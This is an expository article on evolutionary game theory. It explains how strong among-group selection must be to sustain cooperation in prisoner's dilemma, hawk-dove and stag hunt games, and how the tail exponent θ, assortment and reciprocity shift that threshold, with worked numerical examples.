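# How strong among-group selection must be to sustain cooperation, and how interaction graphs change the threshold

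## Cooperation, defection and selection at two levels

Evolutionary game theory studies how the mix of behaviours in a population changes when individuals that do well leave more copies of themselves. One of its oldest problems is cooperation. A cooperator gives up some of its own reproductive success to benefit others, while a defector takes the benefit and gives up nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* illustrates the problem with vervet monkeys. Monkeys that give alarm calls draw a predator's attention to themselves, and those that keep quiet still benefit from the warning, so natural selection among individuals should remove the callers. One possible answer is that many populations are divided into groups. Silent monkeys out-reproduce callers within any one group, but a group full of callers may survive and spread where a silent group dies out.

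Selection then acts in opposite directions at two levels. In within-group selection, individuals replace other members of their own group at rates that depend on individual payoffs. In among-group selection, whole groups copy themselves and replace other groups at rates that depend on the groups' payoffs. (Many authors write "between-group selection" or "group selection".) The relative selection strength, λ, is the strength of among-group selection divided by that of within-group selection. Cooperation survives in the long run if λ is above a threshold, λ*, and disappears if λ is below it. Most of the mathematics concerns what determines λ* and how it changes when group members interact with a few fixed neighbours instead of with anyone in the group.

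### The game

Cooney, Levin and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups*, describe an encounter between two individuals with three numbers. A cooperator gives its partner a benefit b and incurs a cost c. When two cooperators meet, each receives an additional payoff d, which is positive if they achieve more together than the sum of their separate efforts and negative if they partly duplicate each other's work.

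| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a cooperator | b − c + d | −c |
| Payoff to a defector | b | 0 |

The case d = 0 is the donation game. With b = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn nothing. If a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator loses 1. Whatever the partner does, a player earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating.

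Now put these individuals in a large group in which a fraction x cooperate and everyone meets everyone. A share x of a cooperator's partners are cooperators and the rest are defectors, so its average payoff is

π_C(x) = (b − c + d)x − c(1 − x) = (b + d)x − c.

A defector earns b from each cooperator and nothing from anyone else, so π_D(x) = bx. In the numerical example, a cooperator earns 3x − 1 and a defector earns 3x, so a defector always earns exactly 1 more than the cooperators in its own group. But a cooperator in a group that is 90% cooperators earns 1.7, while a defector in a group that is 10% cooperators earns 0.3, and among-group selection can act on this difference between groups.

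The group payoff G(x) is the average over all members:

G(x) = xπ_C(x) + (1 − x)π_D(x) = (b − c)x + dx².

For b = 3, c = 1 and d = 0, this is just 2x, so a group does better the more cooperators it has. A negative d bends the line downwards. If d is below −(b − c)/2, the curve peaks before full cooperation, at x* = −(b − c)/(2d). (Cooney and colleagues print this formula without the minus sign.) With d = −1.5 and the same b and c, an all-cooperator group averages 0.5 per member and a group with two-thirds cooperators averages 0.67, so having some defectors makes the group better off.

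Something like this happens in yeast. Cooney (2018), in *The Replicator Dynamics for Multilevel Selection in Evolutionary Games*, cites an experiment by Maclean and colleagues in which "cooperator" cells used metabolic resources to make invertase, a protein that breaks down complex sugars, and "cheater" cells ate the products without making invertase. Under certain conditions, the mixed populations had the highest fitness.

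### Selection inside one group

The standard description of selection in a single large group is the replicator equation, which goes back to Taylor and Jonker. In words: a strategy's share of the group grows when its payoff is above the group average and shrinks when its payoff is below, at a speed proportional both to the gap and to the share it already has. With two strategies this becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[π_C(x) − π_D(x)].

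The same equation applies whether individuals breed or learn from more successful ones, so it is not specific to genes. The factor x(1 − x) makes change slow when either type is rare.

For the game above, the bracket equals d·x − c, where d is the extra payoff, x is the share of cooperators and c is the cost. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the four payoffs rank b > b − c + d > 0 > −c, that is, when c − b < d < c. The lower limit ensures that two cooperators earn more than two defectors, and the upper limit ensures that defecting against a cooperator earns more than cooperating. The bracket then changes linearly from −c at x = 0 to d − c at x = 1. Both values are negative, so the share of cooperators falls at every mixed composition and the group ends up all defectors.

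In the donation game, the ratio of cooperators to defectors within a group shrinks by the factor e^(−ct) over a time t. With c = 1, a group that starts at 99% cooperators falls to 50% after about 4.6 units of time and to 1% after about 9.2. The benefit b does not affect this rate, because cooperators and defectors in the same group receive it equally. A larger b raises the group's average payoff during the decline, but this matters only if groups compete.

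Other rankings of the payoffs give other outcomes, and *Analysis of Multilevel Replicator Dynamics for General Two-Strategy Social Dilemmas* (Cooney, 2019) sorts games by these rankings. In a hawk-dove game, the best reply is to defect against a cooperator and cooperate against a defector, so whichever type is rare has the advantage and the group settles at a stable mix. This cannot happen in the table above when c is positive, because it requires a cooperative act that leaves the cooperator better off even when the partner gives nothing back. In a stag hunt, which the table gives when d > c, the best reply is to match the partner's move. Cooperators take over if their share starts above c/d and vanish if it starts below, so with c = 1 and d = 2 the dividing line is one half. Of the three games, only the prisoner's dilemma leaves no cooperators from any mixed start, which makes it the hard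 test for among-group selection.

### Who meets whom

All of this assumes that the group is well-mixed, meaning that every member is equally likely to interact with every other. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, treat the well-mixed population as a reference point and note that real populations usually differ from it, because neighbours meet more often than distant individuals and friends more often than strangers. A graph, or network, represents these patterns by placing individuals at points and letting them interact only along the lines between them. In a k-regular graph, every individual has exactly k neighbours. A large square lattice is an example with k = 4, and the results on selection in such graphs require k to be at least 3. Here the graph describes interactions within a group, and the groups still compete as wholes.

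A model on a graph also needs an update rule, which specifies who replaces whom and in what order. The three common rules all use fitness, the rate of reproduction, which in these models is a baseline of 1 plus a small multiple of the payoff.

- **Death-birth:** a random individual dies, and its neighbours compete for the empty place with chances proportional to their fitness.
- **Birth-death:** an individual reproduces with a chance proportional to its fitness, and its offspring takes the place of a random neighbour.
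- **Imitation:** a random individual reviews its strategy and either keeps it or copies a neighbour's, with chances proportional to fitness.

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) compared the three update rules in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*. Death-birth and birth-death updating differ only in the order of the two events, as Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013) stress in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*. Yet in a single population, death-birth updating can favour cooperation and birth-death updating never does, because the graph in effect changes the payoffs when a cooperator meets a defector, and the size of the change depends on the rule.

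### Groups that replace groups

The two-level model adds the reproduction of whole groups to the reproduction of individuals. Luo introduced the framework with a fixed advantage for one type of individual and a fixed group benefit from the other. In 2018, Cooney made both depend on the payoffs of a game. An individual reproduces at rate 1 + w_I × (its payoff), and its offspring replaces a random member of the same group. A group copies itself at rate Λ(1 + w_G × (its group payoff)), and the copy, defectors included, replaces a random group. Here w_I and w_G set how strongly payoffs count at each level, and Λ sets how often group events occur relative to individual ones. Together they give λ = Λw_G/w_I. A group event can represent one group dying and another reproducing, or one community adopting the whole make-up of another.

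Three groups of three members are enough to illustrate selection at two levels. The groups contain two, one and zero cooperators, with b = 3, c = 1 and d = 0. Each member plays the other two in its group and receives the average payoff from the two games.

| Group | A cooperator earns | A defector earns | Group payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators, one defector | 0.5 | 3 | 1.33 |
| One cooperator, two defectors | −1 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
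| Three defectors | none present | 0 | 0 |

If the defector in the top group reproduces and its offspring replaces one of that group's two cooperators, the number of cooperators in the population falls from three to two. If the top group instead copies itself and the copy replaces the all-defector group, the number rises from three to five. An individual event changes the number of cooperators in a group by at most one, while a group event can change it by several at once.

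Neither event is certain, so the comparison uses the average over all possible next events. In each mixed group, a defector earns 2.5 more than a cooperator. A birth changes the number of cooperators only when one type replaces the other, so this difference is multiplied by the number of cooperators times the number of defectors, divided by group size, which is 2 × 1/3 in both mixed groups. Within-group selection therefore removes cooperators at an average rate of 5/3 × w_I in each mixed group, or 10/3 × w_I in total. At the group level, the group that dies holds one cooperator on average. Copying the top group therefore adds one cooperator on average, copying the all-defector group removes one, and copying the middle group leaves the number unchanged. The top group's payoff is 4/3 higher than the all-defector group's, so among-group selection adds cooperators at an average rate of 4/3 ×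 Λw_G. The two rates balance when λ = 2.5.

That figure applies only to the current makeup of the groups, which the next event changes, so it is not the threshold λ*. Among-group selection needs differences among groups, and it tends to reduce them. If all three groups came to have two cooperators each, copying one over another would change nothing, while within-group selection would keep reducing the number of cooperators in each. Finding the long-run threshold requires tracking the whole distribution of groups through time, which is much easier with very many very large groups because the chance effects of single events average out.

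### The dispute over group selection

Darwin suggested in 1871 that a tribe whose members sacrificed themselves for one another would defeat most other tribes, even though those individuals often left no children. For decades afterwards, many biologists explained behaviour by the good of the group or the species without asking whether selection could produce such behaviour. Krupp (2024), in *Three Paths Through the Levels of Selection*, dates the open dispute to 1962, when Wynne-Edwards proposed that group-level selection had shaped animals to regulate their own reproduction and keep their numbers in balance with resources. Maynard Smith in 1964 and Williams in 1966 strongly criticised the idea.

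Williams argued that selection on individuals explained most supposed group adaptations more simply. Maynard Smith's models suggested that group selection needed special conditions, such as small groups and little migration. The most lasting objection, which Dawkins later named "subversion from within", is that a single selfish mutant in a group of altruists out-reproduces them. Since individuals have much shorter generations than groups, selfishness spreads within the group before groups have had time to compete. Hamilton's theory of kin selection offered another route to altruism. A gene for helping can spread if the benefit to the recipient, multiplied by the relatedness between helper and recipient, exceeds the cost to the helper.

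Group selection returned from the 1970s onward in more careful forms, now usually called multilevel selection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005), the criticisms of the 1960s had actually undermined the idea of group benefit, and later laboratory, field and breeding experiments showed that selection among groups can produce evolutionary change very effectively. Breeding experiments are weaker evidence about nature than they may seem, though, because the experimenter sets the strength of selection among groups, which is uncertain in the wild.

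Much of the later debate has been about whether multilevel selection and kin selection are the same theory in different notation. Martins and Nomura (2026), in *Beyond formal equivalence*, reviewed 94 studies, of which 68 addressed that question. Twelve affirmed the equivalence without qualification, three rejected it, and the other 53 held that it depends on the case or that the two theories still offer different explanations. Bourrat (2024), in *Independence and the Levels of Selection*, raises a more basic doubt, arguing that the two levels cannot be independent in any strong sense because, if groups have a maximum size, a kind of group cannot multiply for long unless its members multiply too. This is a fair point about what a "level" is, but the model above does not depend on it, since it only specifies two kinds of event and a rate for each.

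The objection about subversion is different because it concerns magnitudes: groups of cooperators do better, but the advantage supposedly cannot act fast enough. Whether that is right depends on how λ compares with λ*. For the prisoner's dilemma, λ* depends on how much a lone defector gains among cooperators, how much better an all-cooperator group does than an all-defector one, and how rare nearly all-cooperator groups are at the start.

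## The threshold strength of among-group selection

### From single births to one equation

We can follow three groups of three by hand, but with M groups of N members each, it is easier to count how many groups have each composition. Let f_i be the share of groups that contain i cooperators.

In 2014, Luo derived a single equation from this count by letting the population grow without limit in two stages, and in 2018 Cooney did the same for births that depend on game payoffs. In the first stage, the number of groups, M, goes to infinity. One event changes a share f_i by 1/M, and the number of events per unit of time grows in proportion to M, so the variance of the change per unit of time is of order M × 1/M² = 1/M and goes to zero. The shares then follow deterministic ordinary differential equations, one for each possible number of cooperators.

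In the second stage, the group size N goes to infinity too. The fraction x = i/N can now take any value from 0 to 1, and a density f(t, x) replaces the list of shares. The share of groups with between 60% and 70% cooperators, for example, is the area under f between 0.6 and 0.7. Random drift, the chance wandering of a group's composition, carries a factor of 1/N and drops out at this stage, though a different scaling of the rates keeps it, as in *Two level natural selection with a quasi-stationarity approach* (2019). What remains is

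∂f/∂t = −∂/∂x { x(1 − x)[π_C(x) − π_D(x)] f(t, x) } + λ f(t, x)[G(x) − Ḡ(t)],

where Ḡ(t) = ∫₀¹ G(y) f(t, y) dy is the average payoff in the whole population.

The first term on the right describes within-group selection. Inside the curly brackets, x(1 − x)[π_C(x) − π_D(x)] comes from the replicator equation for a single group and gives the rate at which a group's composition x changes. In a prisoner's dilemma this rate is negative, so every mixed group moves towards x = 0. The derivative in front converts this rate into a change in density, which rises at a given x if groups arrive from more cooperative compositions faster than they leave for less cooperative ones. This term changes the composition of groups but not their total number.

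The second term is among-group selection. Groups with a payoff above the population average multiply, and groups below it decline in number, at a rate proportional to the difference. This is again a replicator equation, with groups in place of individuals. Copying groups can make an existing composition more common, but it doesn't move any group along the axis, so it cannot produce a composition that no group has.

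If we measure time in units of 1/w_I, the only parameters are the payoffs and λ = Λw_G/w_I. The baseline rates of reproduction cancel because copying groups without regard to payoff leaves the shares unchanged on average. λ therefore compares how fast payoff differences among groups change the population with how fast payoff differences within groups do. If payoffs count equally at both levels, λ = 4 requires each group to copy itself four times as often as each individual reproduces, which few real populations could do. But λ is also 4 if group events are a hundred times rarer than individual births and payoffs count four hundred times as much in them. The old objection that groups reproduce too slowly concerns Λ alone, and it holds only if w_G/w_I is too small to compensate for a low Λ.

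In the donation game, where the defector's advantage is always c, rescaling time turns this into Luo's original equation with λ replaced by λ(b − c)/c.

### How rare the most cooperative groups are

Within-group selection wears down every mixed group, so any cooperation left after a long time must come from groups that started very close to full cooperation. What matters is how quickly such groups thin out towards x = 1, and the tail exponent θ measures this. The simplest family of starting distributions has the density

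f(0, x) = θ(1 − x)^(θ−1), with θ > 0.

The share of groups with at most a fraction y of defectors is then y^θ.

| θ | Density near full cooperation | Groups with at least 90% cooperators | Groups with at least 99% cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | rises without limit | 32% | 10% |
| 1 | flat | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | falls to zero in a straight line | 1% | 0.01% |
| 3 | falls to zero as a square | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

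A distribution outside this family has tail exponent θ if the share of groups with at most a fraction y of defectors, divided by y^θ, tends to a positive finite number as y shrinks to zero. θ therefore depends on the shape of the tail, not its size, although Cooney and colleagues suggest thinking of it as the inverse of the size of the initial cohort of highly cooperative groups, which works as a first impression. For example, if 99% of the groups in a population come from the θ = 3 distribution and 1% from the flat one, the population's tail exponent is 1, because almost all the groups close enough to full cooperation come from the flat distribution.

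In 2019 Cooney proved that θ stays constant over time in every prisoner's dilemma and hawk-dove game. In groups where the fraction of defectors, y = 1 − x, is tiny, y grows at the rate π_D(1) − π_C(1), the payoff advantage of a lone defector among cooperators. Within-group selection therefore multiplies every tiny y by nearly the same factor over any given period. Among-group selection also multiplies the number of these groups by a common factor, since their payoffs are nearly equal. So both processes change how many groups are near full cooperation, but not the power of y with which these groups become rarer as y approaches 0.

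### Loss against gain

The threshold comes from comparing two rates. Suppose only within-group selection acts, and a group is still above some fixed fraction of cooperators, say half, after a long time t. Its fraction of defectors grew at the rate π_D(1) − π_C(1) for nearly the whole period, so it must have started at roughly e^(−[π_D(1) − π_C(1)]t) or less. The share of groups that started this close to full cooperation is, up to a constant factor, that number raised to the power θ. Within-group selection alone therefore makes the share of groups above the fixed fraction decay exponentially at the rate θ[π_D(1) − π_C(1)].

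The groups that remain above the line have meanwhile spent almost all their time near x = 1, earning about G(1). Groups that fell early have spent theirs near x = 0, earning about G(0). Among-group selection thus multiplies the highly cooperative groups, relative to the all-defector ones, at the rate λ[G(1) − G(0)]. Cooperation survives if this gain exceeds the loss, that is, if λ is above

λ* = θ[π_D(1) − π_C(1)] / [G(1) − G(0)].

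In terms of the game, a lone defector among cooperators earns b while they earn b − c + d, a difference of c − d. An all-cooperator group averages b − c + d and an all-defector group averages 0. So

λ* = θ(c − d)/(b − c + d).

In a donation game with b = 1.5 and c = 1, the lone defector's advantage is 1 and the all-cooperator group's advantage is 0.5. If θ = 2, then λ* = 2 × 1/0.5 = 4.

In the exact solution for this game without among-group selection, the share of groups with a majority of cooperators falls from about 45 in a million at t = 5 to about 2 in a billion at t = 10, a factor of about 22,000. Over the same period, among-group selection multiplies the number of nearly all-cooperator groups, relative to all-defector groups, by e^(2.5λ). This factor is about 1,800 for λ = 3, which is too small to offset the fall, and about 270,000 for λ = 5, which is more than enough. For λ = 4 it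 is about 22,000, which matches the fall.

For any donation game, λ > λ* is the same condition as

b/c > 1 + θ/λ.

With θ = 2, the benefit must exceed three times the cost if λ = 1, 1.5 times the cost if λ = 4, and 1.1 times the cost if λ = 20. As λ goes to zero, the required benefit-to-cost ratio grows without limit. This agrees with the result that no ratio sustains cooperation in a single well-mixed group.

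Increasing the extra payoff d lowers the gain from defecting against cooperators and raises the payoff of an all-cooperator group, so small changes in d can change the threshold a great deal. With b = 1.5, c = 1 and θ = 2, the threshold is 4 at d = 0, 2 at d = 0.25 and 10 at d = −0.25. As d approaches −0.5, the all-cooperator group's advantage over the all-defector group shrinks to zero and the threshold goes to infinity.

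The only payoffs in the formula are those at full cooperation and full defection, even though most groups start out mixed. Because of the factor x(1 − x), a group stays near full cooperation for a long time, passes through the middle fairly quickly and then stays near full defection, so in the long run only the payoffs at the two ends matter. Cooney and Mori (2022), in *Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection*, obtained the same threshold for any smooth payoff functions, provided that defectors get higher payoffs than cooperators at every composition and all-cooperator groups do better than all-defector groups.

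In one kind of task, the group's payoff rises steadily with each additional cooperator. In another, the group earns almost nothing until 95% of its members cooperate, and then its payoff climbs steeply to the same maximum. If the lone defector's advantage is also the same in both tasks, λ* is therefore the same. This equality relies on groups being very large, because a group of 20 has no possible composition between 95% and 100% cooperators.

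The formula also covers other ways of learning inside a group. Under the Fermi rule, which Cooney gives as an example, individuals compare payoffs in pairs, and their response levels off when the difference is large. The rate of within-group change becomes x(1 − x) tanh(s[π_C(x) − π_D(x)]/2), where s is the sensitivity to payoffs. In λ*, tanh[s(c − d)/2] then replaces the lone defector's advantage c − d. The tanh term cannot exceed 1, so once the temptation to defect is large, increasing it further hardly speeds up the loss of cooperators.

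### The population above the threshold

If λ exceeds λ*, the population approaches a steady distribution of group compositions. In the donation game it has a simple form,

f(x) ∝ x^(a−1)(1 − x)^(θ−1), with a = λ(b − c)/c − θ,

which statisticians know as a beta distribution. The threshold is visible in the exponent a, which is positive only if λ > λ*. If a is zero or negative, the area under the curve near x = 0 is infinite, and the formula no longer describes a distribution at all. Other prisoner's dilemmas add a factor that depends on c − dx, but the condition for a finite area is again λ > λ*.

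In the example with b = 1.5, c = 1 and θ = 2, the steady distribution changes with λ as follows.

| λ | Average share of cooperators | Most common type of group | Groups with a majority of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or less | 0% | all defectors | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | all defectors | 12% |
| 6 | 33% | all defectors | 25% |
| 8 | 50% | half cooperators | 50% |
| 20 | 80% | 87.5% cooperators | 98% |

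Cooperation rises gradually from zero above the threshold. In the donation game, the average share of cooperators is 1 − λ*/λ, so a population just above λ* has almost none. From λ = 4 to λ = 6, groups without cooperators are still the most common. In general, this holds up to λ* + c/(b − c + d). (Cooney prints the limit as λ* + c, which would be 5 here, but calculating it from the density gives 6.) For very large λ, the average payoff approaches that of an all-cooperator group but never exceeds it.

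The distribution stays steady even though every mixed group keeps losing cooperators, because copies of more cooperative groups keep replacing less cooperative ones. In the example with λ = 6, the steady density is 2(1 − x), which is also the starting density of the θ = 2 family. A population that starts with this density therefore keeps it.

### Hawk-dove games and stag hunts

In a hawk-dove game, each group settles at a stable mix, with a fraction x_eq of cooperators. The loss of nearly all-cooperator groups proceeds as before, but their competitors are now groups at this mix. Cooney accordingly found the threshold

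λ* = θ[π_D(1) − π_C(1)] / [G(1) − G(x_eq)].

The threshold also has a slightly different meaning here, because λ* is the strength above which among-group selection adds to the cooperation that individual selection already maintains. Below λ*, every group settles at x_eq, where some cooperators persist. Above λ*, the population keeps a spread of groups between x_eq and full cooperation.

The classic version of the game, from Maynard Smith and Price, is a contest over a resource of value V. Two doves, the cooperators, share it equally. A hawk takes all of it from a dove. Two hawks fight, and each gets V/2 on average but loses K/2 from fighting, where K is larger than V. Within a group, the stable mix contains a fraction (K − V)/K of doves, and substituting the payoffs into the formula gives λ* = θK/V.

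Perhaps surprisingly, the threshold is higher when fights are more harmful. With V = 2 and K = 4, half the members of a settled group are doves and the group averages 0.5, while an all-dove group averages 1. With K = 20, fighting is so harmful that individual selection alone makes 90% of the members doves, and the group averages 0.9. An all-dove group still averages 1, and a lone hawk among doves still gains 1. The advantage of an all-dove group over a settled one therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the threshold rises from 2θ to 10θ.

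In stag hunts, any positive strength of among-group selection, λ, can sustain cooperation. Within-group selection favours cooperators when their share of a group is above the dividing line c/d, so nearly all-cooperator groups have no steady loss of cooperators that among-group selection must offset. These groups also earn more than all-defector groups, so they eventually take over for any positive λ. *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation* (Cooney, 2020) states that some groups must start above the dividing line for this to happen.

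A small λ makes the takeover slow. Suppose b = 1.5, c = 1 and d = 2, so the dividing line is one half and an all-cooperator group averages 2.5. If one group in a thousand starts above the line and λ = 0.1, the ratio of cooperative to defecting groups grows at a rate of 0.25 once the groups have settled internally. The two types are equally common after roughly 28 units of time. With λ = 0.001 this would take about 2,800 units, and a real population might well change in other ways first.

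### What the proofs require of the starting distribution

The comparison of rates explains the formula but doesn't prove it, because it ignores the groups in transit and assumes that the population settles down. Luo and Mattingly proved the formula for a fixed individual advantage, a case that includes the donation game. In 2018 Cooney extended the proof to prisoner's dilemmas with c = 1 and d = −1, for which the within-group equation has an explicit solution. Most games have no such solution, so in 2019 Cooney bounded the true path of a group between a faster and a slower path that can both be written down. Using these bounds, Cooney proved that cooperation disappears below λ* in every prisoner's dilemma with b > c.

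For b < c, where the first few cooperators lower a group's payoff, the proof of extinction did not cover values of λ just below λ*. Above λ*, Cooney had found the steady distributions but only conjectured that populations converge to them.

Cooney and Mori closed both gaps. They first studied a simpler population in which groups multiply but none die, so its total size grows exponentially. The growth rate is the larger of λG(0) and λG(1) − θ[π_D(1) − π_C(1)]. The first term comes from groups that have already fallen to full defection, and the second from groups still close to full cooperation, after subtracting their losses. The two terms are equal exactly at λ*. Dividing by the total size recovers the original model, and the faster-growing part determines its long-run composition.

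Their convergence theorem requires the initial distribution to have a tail exponent θ greater than zero in the strict sense given above, which means that the share of groups near full cooperation divided by y^θ tends to a positive finite number. If λ > λ*, the population then converges to the steady distribution with the same θ. The convergence is in the sense that the average of any continuous function of x over the groups, such as the share of cooperators, approaches its value in the steady distribution. Nothing else about the initial distribution affects the limit, so two populations with the same payoffs, λ and θ end up with the same distribution even if one began with mostly defecting groups and the other with mostly mixed ones.

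Some starting distributions have no single tail exponent. For example, the groups near full cooperation might form clumps separated by wide gaps, so that the groups thin out like y at some scales and like y³ at others. For such distributions, Cooney and Mori define two exponents, which are 1 and 3 in this example, and show that the smaller one sets the threshold. In the donation game with b = 1.5 and c = 1, the threshold is then 2.

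Below λ*, all groups still become all-defector groups. Above λ*, the general result is weak persistence, which is weaker than convergence. It means that the average share of cooperators keeps returning above some fixed positive level, though it may stay below that level for long stretches. The population also converges to a steady distribution if the tail is regular, but it never settles on one if the two exponents differ.

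The same paper confirms the earlier conjectures for hawk-dove games and stag hunts. It treats groups above and below the within-group dividing point as two competing subpopulations, and the one with the higher growth rate takes over.

### Starting with no defectors, or never close to it

The threshold is proportional to θ. In the running example, it is 2 for a flat starting distribution (θ = 1), 4 for θ = 2 and 6 for θ = 3, even though the game is the same in all three cases. At the extremes of θ, the starting distribution alone determines the outcome.

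If some groups start with no defectors, even if only one group in a million does, then θ = 0, and Cooney and Mori prove that the whole population converges to full cooperation for any positive λ. The model has no mutation or migration, so these groups never acquire defectors, and within-group selection cannot change them. In the long run, they out-reproduce all other groups. With b = 1.5, c = 1 and λ = 0.1, they would go from one in a million to as common as all-defector groups in about 280 units of time.

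This result depends on defectors never arising by mutation or arriving from elsewhere. If they occasionally did, the all-cooperator groups would begin to decay like any others, and λ would again have to be large enough to make up for the loss. The result therefore does not show that a few all-cooperator groups are enough to secure cooperation in nature.

Suppose instead that no group starts with more than 99% cooperators. Then θ is infinite, and cooperation disappears however large λ is. Within-group selection only lowers the share of cooperators in a mixed group, and copying only duplicates compositions that already exist. The most cooperative group at any time can therefore be no more cooperative than a group that started at 99% and has been losing cooperators since. Very strong among-group selection fills the population with copies of the best group, but the share of cooperators then falls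 in every copy.

Cooperation can persist from a start with positive θ only if the starting distribution includes groups arbitrarily close to full cooperation, which can replace groups that have decayed. With c = 1, a group that still has a majority of cooperators at t = 20 must have begun with fewer than about two defectors per billion members. An infinitely large group can have a fraction of defectors that small, but a group of a thousand cannot unless it has no defectors. Finite groups also differ in that chance births can turn a mixed group into an all-cooperator one.

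This would also make θ very hard to measure. If one population has a flat starting distribution and another is identical except that it lacks the groups with more than 99.9% cooperators, a sample of a hundred groups from each would usually show no difference. Yet with b = 1.5 and c = 1, cooperation survives in the first population whenever λ exceeds 2 but is lost in the second at every λ. The two populations would also behave much alike for a while, because groups with 99.9% cooperators take about 6.9 units of time to fall to half cooperators. Over a limited period, the number of highly cooperative groups is a better guide to how a population behaves than the exponent θ, which describes the tail only in the limit.

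## Assortment and reciprocity always lower the threshold

In a well-mixed donation game, λ* = θc/(b − c). The c in the numerator is a lone defector's advantage over the cooperators around it, because it receives as much help as they do and saves the cost of helping. This advantage would shrink if defectors received less help than cooperators. Biologists have long studied mechanisms that can cause this within a single group, and Cooney worked out their effect when groups also compete.

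### Meeting one's own type

Cooney takes the simplest scheme, assortment, from Grafen. With probability r, an individual meets a partner of its own type. Otherwise it meets a random member of its group. A lone defector among cooperators then gets the benefit b only in its random encounters, so it earns (1 − r)b on average. The cooperators meet other cooperators either way and earn b − c. The defector's advantage is therefore

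(1 − r)b − (b − c) = c − rb.

Assortment changes nothing in a group with only one type, so an all-cooperator group still averages b − c and an all-defector group 0. The threshold becomes

λ* = θ(c − rb)/(b − c).

The condition λ > λ* is the same as b(λ + rθ) > c(λ + θ), which gives

b/c > 1 + (1 − r)θ/(λ + rθ).

In a single group with assortment, defectors earn c − rb more than cooperators whatever the mix of the two, so cooperators spread only if b/c > 1/r. This is Hamilton's rule, with r as the relatedness. The two-level rule reduces to Hamilton's rule as λ goes to zero, and to the well-mixed rule b/c > 1 + θ/λ as r goes to zero.

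With b = 1.5, c = 1 and θ = 2, assortment of r = 0.2 lowers the threshold from 4 in well-mixed groups to 2 × 0.7/0.5 = 2.8. In a single group, r = 0.2 would not sustain cooperation, because r would have to exceed c/b, or two-thirds. Among-group selection of strength λ = 3 is also too weak if groups are well-mixed. Together, λ = 3 and r = 0.2 do sustain cooperation, although the average share of cooperators is only about 7%. At λ = 5, the share is 44% with r = 0.2 and 20% without assortment.

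Cooney describes such mechanisms as acting synergistically with among-group selection. In the donation game, though, the contributions of assortment and among-group selection just add up. Dividing λ(b − c) > θ(c − rb) by θc and rearranging gives

λ/[θc/(b − c)] + r/(c/b) > 1.

The first term is λ divided by the value cooperation would need without assortment, and the second is r divided by the value it would need without among-group selection. In the example, λ = 3 provides 75% of the requirement and r = 0.2 provides 30%, so the total of 105% is just enough.

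Assortment lowers the threshold most when among-group selection is weak. With θ = 2 and λ = 0.5, raising r from 0 to 0.2 lowers the required benefit-to-cost ratio from 5 to about 2.8. With λ = 20, the same increase lowers the ratio only from 1.10 to 1.08.

If two cooperators also produce an extra payoff d, the threshold is θ(c − d − rb)/(b − c + d), as long as defectors still do better than cooperators at every group composition. With d = −0.25 and the other values as before, the threshold falls from 10 without assortment to 7.6 at r = 0.2. When r reaches 0.8 in this game, rare cooperators start to increase within groups, and each group settles at a stable mix, as in a hawk-dove game. Some cooperation then survives at any λ. Among-group selection adds to it only when λ exceeds 0.4, and this value stays the same until r reaches about 0.83, when cooperators take over every mixed group.

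The model keeps r the same however rare a type is. When r = 0.2, a defector still meets another defector in a fifth of its encounters, even if only one group member in a million defects. This might be realistic if defectors live next to their own offspring, but not if they are scattered. The assumption matters a great deal because λ* depends on the payoff to extremely rare defectors. If r fell to zero as defectors became rare, the threshold would return to its well-mixed value, even if assortment were strong in groups with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors.

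### Refusing to help known defectors

Reciprocity doesn't require defectors to meet each other. In the model of indirect reciprocity, which works through reputation, a cooperator recognises a defector with probability q and then refuses to help it. A lone defector among cooperators therefore earns (1 − q)b, just as it does under assortment with r = q. The threshold is again

λ* = θ(c − qb)/(b − c),

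which gives 2.8 for q = 0.2 in the example.

Assortment and reciprocity give the same threshold but different average payoffs in mixed groups. When a cooperator refuses to help, it saves c but its partner loses b, so the group's average payoff falls. A group with half cooperators averages 0.25 in the well-mixed example and 0.225 under reciprocity with q = 0.2. This difference doesn't affect λ*, which depends only on the payoffs in all-cooperator and all-defector groups.

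The difference is greater when q is high. Under assortment with r = 0.8, cooperators in the example spread inside a group from any starting share. With q = 0.8, they spread only if they already make up more than half the group. When cooperators are very rare, almost nobody rewards them, and they still lose to the defectors they fail to recognise. The one-group rule b/c > 1/q therefore ensures that defectors cannot invade a group of cooperators, but not that cooperators can invade a group of defectors. Inside a group this is a stag hunt, so any positive λ is enough if some groups start above the dividing line.

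The model also assumes that cooperators never mistake one another for defectors. Suppose instead that each cooperator wrongly refuses to help another with probability e. An all-cooperator group then averages (1 − e)(b − c), and the threshold becomes

λ* = θ{(1 − q)b/[(1 − e)(b − c)] − 1}.

The threshold is below the well-mixed value only if q is greater than e. With q = 0.2 and e = 0.1, it is about 3.3. If e rose above 0.2 while q stayed the same, the reputation system would make cooperation harder to sustain than it would be without reputations.

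### Playing the same partner again

In direct reciprocity, two partners play repeatedly, and after each round they play another with probability δ. The game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. Cooperators help in the first round and keep helping until their partner defects. Two cooperators therefore earn (b − c)/(1 − δ) each over the whole game, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets b once and nothing afterwards. The lone defector's advantage is

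b − (b − c)/(1 − δ) = (c − δb)/(1 − δ).

An all-cooperator group averages (b − c)/(1 − δ). The factor 1/(1 − δ) then appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the threshold and cancels:

λ* = θ(c − δb)/(b − c), or b/c > 1 + (1 − δ)θ/(λ + δθ).

Cooney and colleagues print this rule in an appendix table of their 2022 preprint, but the table of simple rules in the main text has

b/c > 1 + (1 − δ)θ/[(1 − δ)λ + δθ].

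This second rule follows if individuals compete on their total payoffs from the repeated game but the payoff of an all-cooperator group includes only one round, b − c. The threshold is then θ(c − δb)/[(1 − δ)(b − c)].

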